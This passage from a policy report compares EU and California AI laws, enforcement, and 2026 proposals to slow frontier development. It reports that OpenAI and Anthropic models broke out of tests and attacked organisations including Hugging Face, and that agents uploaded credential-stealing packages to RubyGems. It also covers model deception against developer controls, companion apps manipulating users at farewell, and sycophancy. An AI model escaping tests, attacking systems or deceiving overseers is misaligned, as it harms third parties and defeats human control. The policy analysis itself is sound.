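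| 2 December 2027 | Duties on listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) links the spread of such images partly to Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which contributed to millions of them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, thought the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem through the platforms, so he decided to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it".

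The resulting rule partly governs how systems are designed. Nobody may sell a system intended for making this material. A company also may not sell a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them, such as cleaning the training data or filtering the output. The Omnibus restricts what companies may sell and how people may use it, but companies may still develop the underlying ability to generate and edit images.

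### Enforcement to date

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model developers, evaluate their models and order them to fix problems. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

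A fine of 3% resembles the loss of current income, which did not deter careless developers in Han and colleagues' short races. Exclusion from the EU market would take away part of the final prize, so it should deter developers more if they believe the Commission would impose it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

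In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission had not fined either company, and a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, which had arrived on 24 November according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

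These cases test whether the Act's rules on models cover harm that arises during development, which is uncertain. LawAI explains that the Act covers models on the EU market, but OpenAI says it never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

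Developers must report "serious incidents", but legislators defined the term for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added models. The definition covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a hack that damages nothing physical may not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but did not report one in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

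Enforcement of the new bans has barely begun. On the day they took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It made these requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Fines for breaking the bans can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

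### Did competition weaken the rules on uses?

People who would first restrain competition between developers expect rules on uses to weaken while that competition continues. The postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems looks like an example.

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council accepted it. The official reasons, given in the law's preamble, were that the technical standards were late, many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and compliance was proving more expensive than expected. Parliament and the Council wrote that keeping the August 2026 date risked adding costs that outweighed the benefits of an earlier start.

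The standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A hiring tool must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would turn this into something a company can measure. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to guess and may have to rebuild its product later. National preparations were also behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact points for enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026).

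Critics saw the Omnibus as deregulation. Before the Commission published the wider package of digital reforms that included it, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions warned that the package would dismantle protections in the name of streamlining. Uuk (2026) reports for FLI in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that such groups were still pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement a year later.

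Some evidence supports the critics. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Omnibus also made permanent changes that late standards cannot explain. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but now need only take measures to support this. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk, and moved machinery to a separate law. For some of these changes, the preamble mentions competitiveness or the burden on small companies. The duty on staff training had applied since February 2025, although an online guide with the same title as the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, claims that nothing already in force was rolled back.

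The choice of dates also counts against a purely technical explanation. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties should begin some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those the fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

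On the other hand, the companies had also asked for a pause in the duties on models, but those duties and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on time. The delay mostly helped makers and users of products such as hiring software and medical devices. If the race between frontier developers had driven the decision, the EU would more likely have delayed the model duties, which are aimed at those developers. It would also have been less likely to add two bans and strengthen the AI Office in the same law.

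The two explanations are compatible. Late standards and missing authorities gave the EU a good reason for some delay, while worry about European competitiveness probably lengthened it and contributed to the permanent changes. But the pressure came mainly from competition between economies and ordinary complaints about cost. A pause in frontier training would not have finished the standards or staffed the national authorities. It might have eased governments' fear of falling behind, but a European maker of medical devices would have had the same compliance costs.

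The new bans support the view that readiness mattered. They began to apply about four months after the Omnibus entered into force, even though the Commission's guidelines on them were still a draft. A company can obey a ban on one kind of image without waiting for a standard on data quality, and the harm was obvious to everyone. Rules like these on particular uses can evidently take effect quickly while developers race, but broad duties covering dozens of uses need more preparation than the EU had expected.

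The delay will have effects beyond 2027. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin may keep selling that type of system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to release hiring tools that are exempt in this way, and a reason to release them before December 2027. If the standards are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again, a lack of standards will no longer be a good explanation.

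## California: from a vetoed model bill to laws on developers and chatbots

Unlike the EU's AI Act, California's best-known AI bill started with the models. The governor vetoed it in 2024, mainly on the grounds that regulation should start with uses, yet a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill. After the veto, legislators turned to the companies that build the largest models, the auditors who check them, and companion chatbots.

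### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million in computing. Companies that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on the same duties if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year. The cost thresholds would have changed only with inflation, so models cheap to train would have stayed outside the law.

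The bill dealt only with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale by a model acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. A developer had duties at each stage:

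- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control, and publish a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could neither use nor release the model.
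- From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The vetoed bill would also have required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off.

The attorney general could sue a developer for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. A court could also order the developer to stop, and the developer might then have lost the race with its competitors as well as some income.

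SB 1047 came closer to restraint than the EU's AI Act does, because the bill's ban covered dangerous models that a company used only internally. Developers also had to explain in their safety protocols how their tests dealt with the possibility that someone might use the model to create another covered model. But the bill did not require developers to wait once they were satisfied with their tests.

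### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, while a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

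Newsom also had an economic reason for caution, because by his count California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

His complaint that the bill covered even basic functions is weaker than it sounds. Developers would have assessed the model as a whole rather than each function, and only for catastrophic harms. A model that can help attack a power grid is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

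Newsom's point that small models may also be dangerous was a better one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was trained to reason before answering. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. But the danger of small models would be an argument for a broader law, which Newsom's message did not propose.

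### SB 53 and the audit laws

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, Nolan (2025) describes it as forcing major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the law, which took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
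|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| **Safety plan** | Publish and follow a plan that meets a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan of the company's own design |
| **Dangerous models** | No use or release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
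| **Outside audit** | Every year | Not required |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Like SB 1047's requirements, SB 53's don't depend on whether a company deploys its model in hiring, medicine or anything else, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 on this point probably wasn't decisive. The lighter burden on developers and the advice of an expert panel he convened after the veto better explain why he signed SB 53.

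Under the law, the state can enforce a company's own promises, but the company may change its safety plan if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law had been in force for about eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that must publish a plan.

SB 53 does deal with some risks that arise before release. Large developers must regularly give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model's deception counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging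 Face. SB 1047 would have covered any case in which a model acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state from January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign to an audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme under which the state approves "independent verification organisations". The news organisation CalMatters lists January 2028 as the deadline for the state agency to set up the scheme.

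Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a standards commission, but legislators removed it in August. The software trade group BSA welcomed that change but still thought a state scheme premature. A company has some reason to volunteer for an audit, because it may help to limit the company's liability if its system does harm. But a company that expects to fail need not ask for one, a weakness that Han and colleagues' voluntary agreement shared. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

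Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and advancing a "kill switch" that the government would check. Both resemble parts of SB 1047, which would have required audits and a shutdown capability.

### Known harms and existing law

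People who want to regulate uses first share Newsom's concern with deployment. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that the law should punish harmful conduct whatever tool somebody used. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law holds the attacker responsible and does not dictate how to make hammers. Fraud, deceptive trade practices and civil rights violations are already illegal, with no exception for AI. Perault proposes training prosecutors, helping agencies share information, and adding laws only for risks backed by evidence. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and has a financial interest in light regulation of model development.

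The hammer example leaves out cars, aircraft and medicines, whose manufacture the law does control. Even a toolmaker may be liable if a badly made hammer injures its owner. But Perault is right that a developer's paperwork does not directly help a fraud victim.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adapt. They also think a model often lacks the information needed to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from phishing (fraud in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy). Email providers and banks have more of that information, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences there.

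Ball, a policy researcher who has since worked at the White House, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, reply that some of the most worrying risks do not depend on what the user does. A model may learn during training to deceive people, and customers will usually be unable to detect it. Rules on customers' conduct do little to stop a model from defrauding those customers. Existing criminal law has a related gap, because crimes such as computer intrusion usually require intent, and in the Hugging Face attack prosecutors would have had trouble finding a person who intended it.

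So the argument from existing law works well when a person decides to do harm or a business relies on a system that makes unfair decisions. It works less well if the model itself starts the harmful act. How much weight each kind of case deserves depends largely on whether one expects AI to remain a tool in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

### Room to experiment

Perault's other main concern is start-ups. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law on model development, but a start-up can't, so such a law may leave customers with fewer companies to choose from. He compares AI with the internet, where governments regulated websites and other applications but left the underlying protocols alone, and developers could build on them freely.

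Ball and Ramakrishnan share his dislike of rules based on a model's computing power, but think rules on uses can restrict experiments even more because they apply to so many people. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that materially affect access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. The bill exempted small businesses as users, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think such bills would still deter companies from trying AI and leave decisions about it to senior managers.

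They prefer to regulate any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. This would cover perhaps five to ten American companies and no ordinary start-up. It therefore addresses Perault's concern about competition more directly than his own proposal, under which start-ups would still be subject to every rule on uses.

But HB 1709 is a poor guide to use rules in general. In September 2026 California adopted SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, a business chamber complained that this law's definitions were also too broad. But the law covers a few named decisions and specifies what employers may not do, so they don't need to assess every algorithm they use.

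### Resilience in place of control

The physicist Steven Koonin, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and formerly chief scientist at the oil company BP, argues from feasibility. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers rules on uses workable and already under way. He thinks rules that try to restrain AI development worldwide face three obstacles:

- Inspectors can visit a uranium plant, but training an AI model looks from outside like any other computing, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.
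- Countries abandon agreements that become costly, and a country that limits its AI while its rivals cheat risks military as well as economic disadvantage.
- Doctors, farmers and many others already benefit from AI, so no government could keep up a policy of restraint for long.

He would therefore put effort into protecting infrastructure and detecting attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour this approach, which they call resilience. They argue that limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They add that defenders can also use AI, for instance to find software bugs before attackers do.

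Resilience helps against models from any country, including those nobody can regulate, but it takes time to build. A hospital or water company may need years to replace old software, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adopt AI slowly applies to defenders at least as much as to attackers. If frontier models improve faster than institutions can protect themselves, some restraint on development would give those institutions more time.

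Koonin's verification argument is also weaker against a law that applies within one country. His example of training that would be indistinguishable from weather forecasting is a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster. The largest frontier runs need far more equipment, and a domestic regulator can demand records and question staff instead of relying on what inspectors see from outside. Koonin accepts much of this. He would require American laboratories to document capabilities, test results and incidents for a government body, which could order them to reduce a risk. He insists only that nobody mistake this for control over AI worldwide.

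Ball and Ramakrishnan also support investment in resilience, especially if dangerous models become widespread. Unlike those who hold a stricter uses-first position, they think the government should not wait for harmful uses before examining what happens inside the companies.

### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies because they change more slowly than models. A law tied to computing power must say whether training includes failed runs that had to be restarted, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. It must also say whether it covers a smaller model built with a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. States might answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another. Tying the law directly to dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid it by not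 testing for them.

A law tied to a company's spending avoids these questions, and it can cover matters unrelated to any particular model, such as vetting staff and protecting trade secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, whose products and practices change constantly. Drugs, by contrast, stay much the same after approval, so it makes sense to regulate each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report new capabilities and dangerous tendencies at regular intervals, whether or not these belong to what the company calls a new model.

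They acknowledge that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and labour law, and that so few companies are involved that evasion would be obvious. But spending on general-purpose AI also needs a definition, and companies that combine general-purpose AI with advertising or cloud computing will dispute which spending counts.

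Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise a more serious objection, that danger can come from a company below the limit. If cheap models could help people make biological weapons, a law covering ten large companies would not address most of the problem. They say they have no very good answer, but argue that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary because new risks are likely to appear at those companies first.

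Their proposal also does not specify what the companies must do, which could be anything from annual disclosures to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants. Disclosures alone would not slow the race, and public ones could make the leading developer less careful, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Confidential reports to a regulator, which Koonin favours, would avoid that risk.

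SB 53 is a compromise between regulating models and regulating companies. Its computing threshold applies to the model, its revenue threshold applies to the company, and most of its duties concern how the company manages risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested such a mixture as a sensible intermediate step. The law still wouldn't cover a small developer that reached dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

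### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243 regulates the design of companion chatbots, which talk with users in a human-like way and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation may sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

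Several deaths helped prompt the law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including a claim that the app was a defective product. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several other cases, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, blaming his suicide on months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility.

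There is little evidence on compliance. Operators do not have to start sending the state annual reports on crisis referrals until July 2027. The clearest change in the industry came before the law took effect. In November 2025, Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to users under 18, which SB 243 does not require. But the company was also facing lawsuits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, so it is impossible to say how much the law contributed. A company can avoid some of the law's duties by not finding out which users are minors.

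California's legislators evidently thought SB 243 left gaps. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors and requires independent child-safety audits of chatbot operators, Mondaq reports. These audits should provide better evidence than operators' own reports. Another law, SB 867, expands chatbot safety requirements, according to Mondaq's *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026).

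China regulated similar products at about the same time, with rules on human-like interactive AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further than SB 243 in several ways. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as minors, and required a human to take over if a user expressly threatened suicide. It also barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required a security assessment for services with more than a million registered users.

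China's system is hard to copy because its regulator also controls political content, and an American court might strike down similar orders on free-speech grounds. But both governments adopted rules on chatbots while their companies were competing to build stronger models. Like the EU's new bans, this counts against the claim that a race keeps such rules from passing, although it doesn't show that either government will enforce them well.

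### Competition for attention

One argument for design rules is that competition for users' attention leads to harmful designs. A chatbot that flatters people, or makes them feel guilty for leaving, may keep them longer than a more honest one, so a company that gives up such tactics loses users to one that doesn't.

Some evidence supports this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the app responded with a manipulative tactic, such as guilt or the suggestion that the user was missing something. In experiments, such responses made people continue a conversation up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. Competition may tempt developers to use these tactics, but they can avoid them, since one of the six apps, which presents itself as a wellness product, used none.

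Competition is also only part of the explanation. Suppose two apps have 500 users each, and one gains 100 from the other by making goodbyes difficult. If the second app copies the tactic and wins back 100, each has 500 users again, but both products are worse. A ban would spare both from this contest. However, an app with all 1,000 users and no rival might use the same tactic if longer conversations brought it more money. Flattery can also come from training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. A monopolist that trained its model on users' approval could make the same mistake. Companies that charge a flat monthly fee have a reason to discourage very long conversations, which use more computing power for the same fee.

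A rule that binds every company removes the fear that a rival will profit from a forbidden tactic, but companies still want to hold users' attention and may look for tactics the rule doesn't mention. SB 243 is weak in this respect because legislators removed an early version's restrictions on unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use. The final law mainly requires disclosure, reminders and a response to crises. California's AB 1709, which bans addictive features on certain platforms for users under 16, and the Chinese draft address the business incentive more directly.

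The second half of the argument, that such rules don't slow anyone's research, is stronger. A company can add reminders, crisis referrals and limits on sexual content without changing when it trains its next model. A frontier developer might lose some revenue or have to move some engineers, but the effect on its research is likely to be small. Character Technologies depends far more on companionship and would lose more, but it isn't among the companies setting the pace of frontier development.

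For the same reason, the rules offer little to people who want restraint. They can stop companies from competing through manipulative farewells without changing the competition to build the most capable model. The two kinds of competition need different remedies, and success in curbing one is weak evidence about whether the other can be curbed.

### Federal law and the states

Whether California's laws last depends partly on the federal government. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order seeking to override such laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

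In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a uniform national standard. According to Koonin, another order in June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met him and endorsed a federal approach that Mondaq describes as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

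Congress had not filled the gap by September, when Newsom said the federal government "must step forward with robust, national regulations", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Amodei also published principles for a federal law that year. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced two bills in 2025. One would ban AI companions for minors, and the other would require developers of advanced systems to take part in federal evaluations. A bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced the same year would instead let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules while they test products. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

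The case for overriding state law is strongest for frontier developers. A model is the same in California and Texas, and conflicting definitions of training or safety incidents would raise costs without improving safety. OpenAI would prefer compulsory independent assessments at the federal level, though it called California's audit laws a step in the right direction. BSA also objects to a separate state scheme. The argument is weaker for chatbots. States have long protected consumers and children, a company can cheaply adjust a reminder for one state, and legislators can compare states' rules to see which work. Trump's December order also excluded child-safety laws from the override it proposed for Congress to consider.

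A federal law that replaced SB 53 with equal or stronger duties would remove the patchwork of state laws and keep the oversight. A federal law that put only voluntary commitments in its place would remove binding duties on developers. If that law also overrode laws such as SB 947, it would remove rules on uses too, and neither side in the debate over which should come first would get what it wants.

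The federal campaign is also better evidence for restraining competition first than the delay to the EU's AI Act. The administration justifies the campaign by the need to stay ahead of other countries, and its order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which is a rule on uses. Competition among nations, more than among companies, has become a reason to attack such rules. The campaign had not stopped California from passing AI laws by the autumn of 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*, Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him that year.

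## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

In July 2026, while California's legislators worked on audits and chatbots, employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow the development of frontier models later, but not for an immediate slowdown. By 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both published limits they wanted the whole industry to accept.

### The employees' letter

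At the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They described the problem studied in the race models, writing that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

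*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, CNN, 2026) described the letter as a call to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) more accurately described it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use. People who thought it was too early to slow down could therefore sign, which helps explain the number of signatures. For the same reason, the letter is weak evidence that the signatories would accept a slowdown that made their own employer lose its lead.

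### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. By then several developers had reported that their models had attacked outside computers during tests. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of models.

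He proposed three steps and did not insist on their order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support because they raise legal problems.
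3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators, but the agreements that would slow development depended on other companies and governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to work on alignment, making models behave as people intend.

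### The replies

Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* covers a longer statement, in which Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies' older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models. OpenAI now also writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to raise a frontier model's capabilities significantly.

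Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

The strongest opposition came from the US and Chinese governments, whose help Amodei most needed. President Trump rejected the idea. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's government dismissed the calls as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook".

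On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. None of these provisions limits the speed of development, so the companies gave up little that matters in a race.

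### The five principles of November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined five principles for a federal law on frontier AI. Lifland (2026) quotes and responds to the principles for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Principle | What a developer would face | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | A duty to assess risks when it starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents | Little |
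| **Testing and auditing** | Compulsory tests by government agencies or outsiders that they license | Some delay while the tests run |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who check its safety practices | None directly, but they could verify a promise to slow down |
| **Speed limit** | A wait of 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones | Slows research that relies on AI |
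| **Pacing the frontier** | A block on models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Can stop training or release |

Only the speed limit and the thresholds are meant to slow development. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, or internal training and use, if it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

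All five principles apply to developers regardless of how customers use their models. Amodei does not want the principles to replace other law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the new law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but would allow a federal law to override the states on subjects such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety. People who want to regulate uses first would lose a lot under that arrangement, since many of the rules they support are state laws.

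Anthropic had earlier promoted a weaker bill, according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer who is critical of the company. Under a draft that Politico reported in October, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise this part. The speed limit in the November essay had no bill text and no sponsor in Congress.

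### How a waiting period works

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build the next, more capable models. Amodei treats it as a matter of degree. Developers have long used models to write code for filtering data, for example, and he does not object to that. He wants to prevent a model from building its successor, which then builds another, without any human intervention or understanding. The waiting period interrupts this loop:

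1. A developer finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, it may not use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Its researchers can go on working with older models, and the rule does not stop the company from selling the new one.
3. After the wait, the developer may use the model to work on its successor. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.
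4. A new wait begins when the successor is ready.

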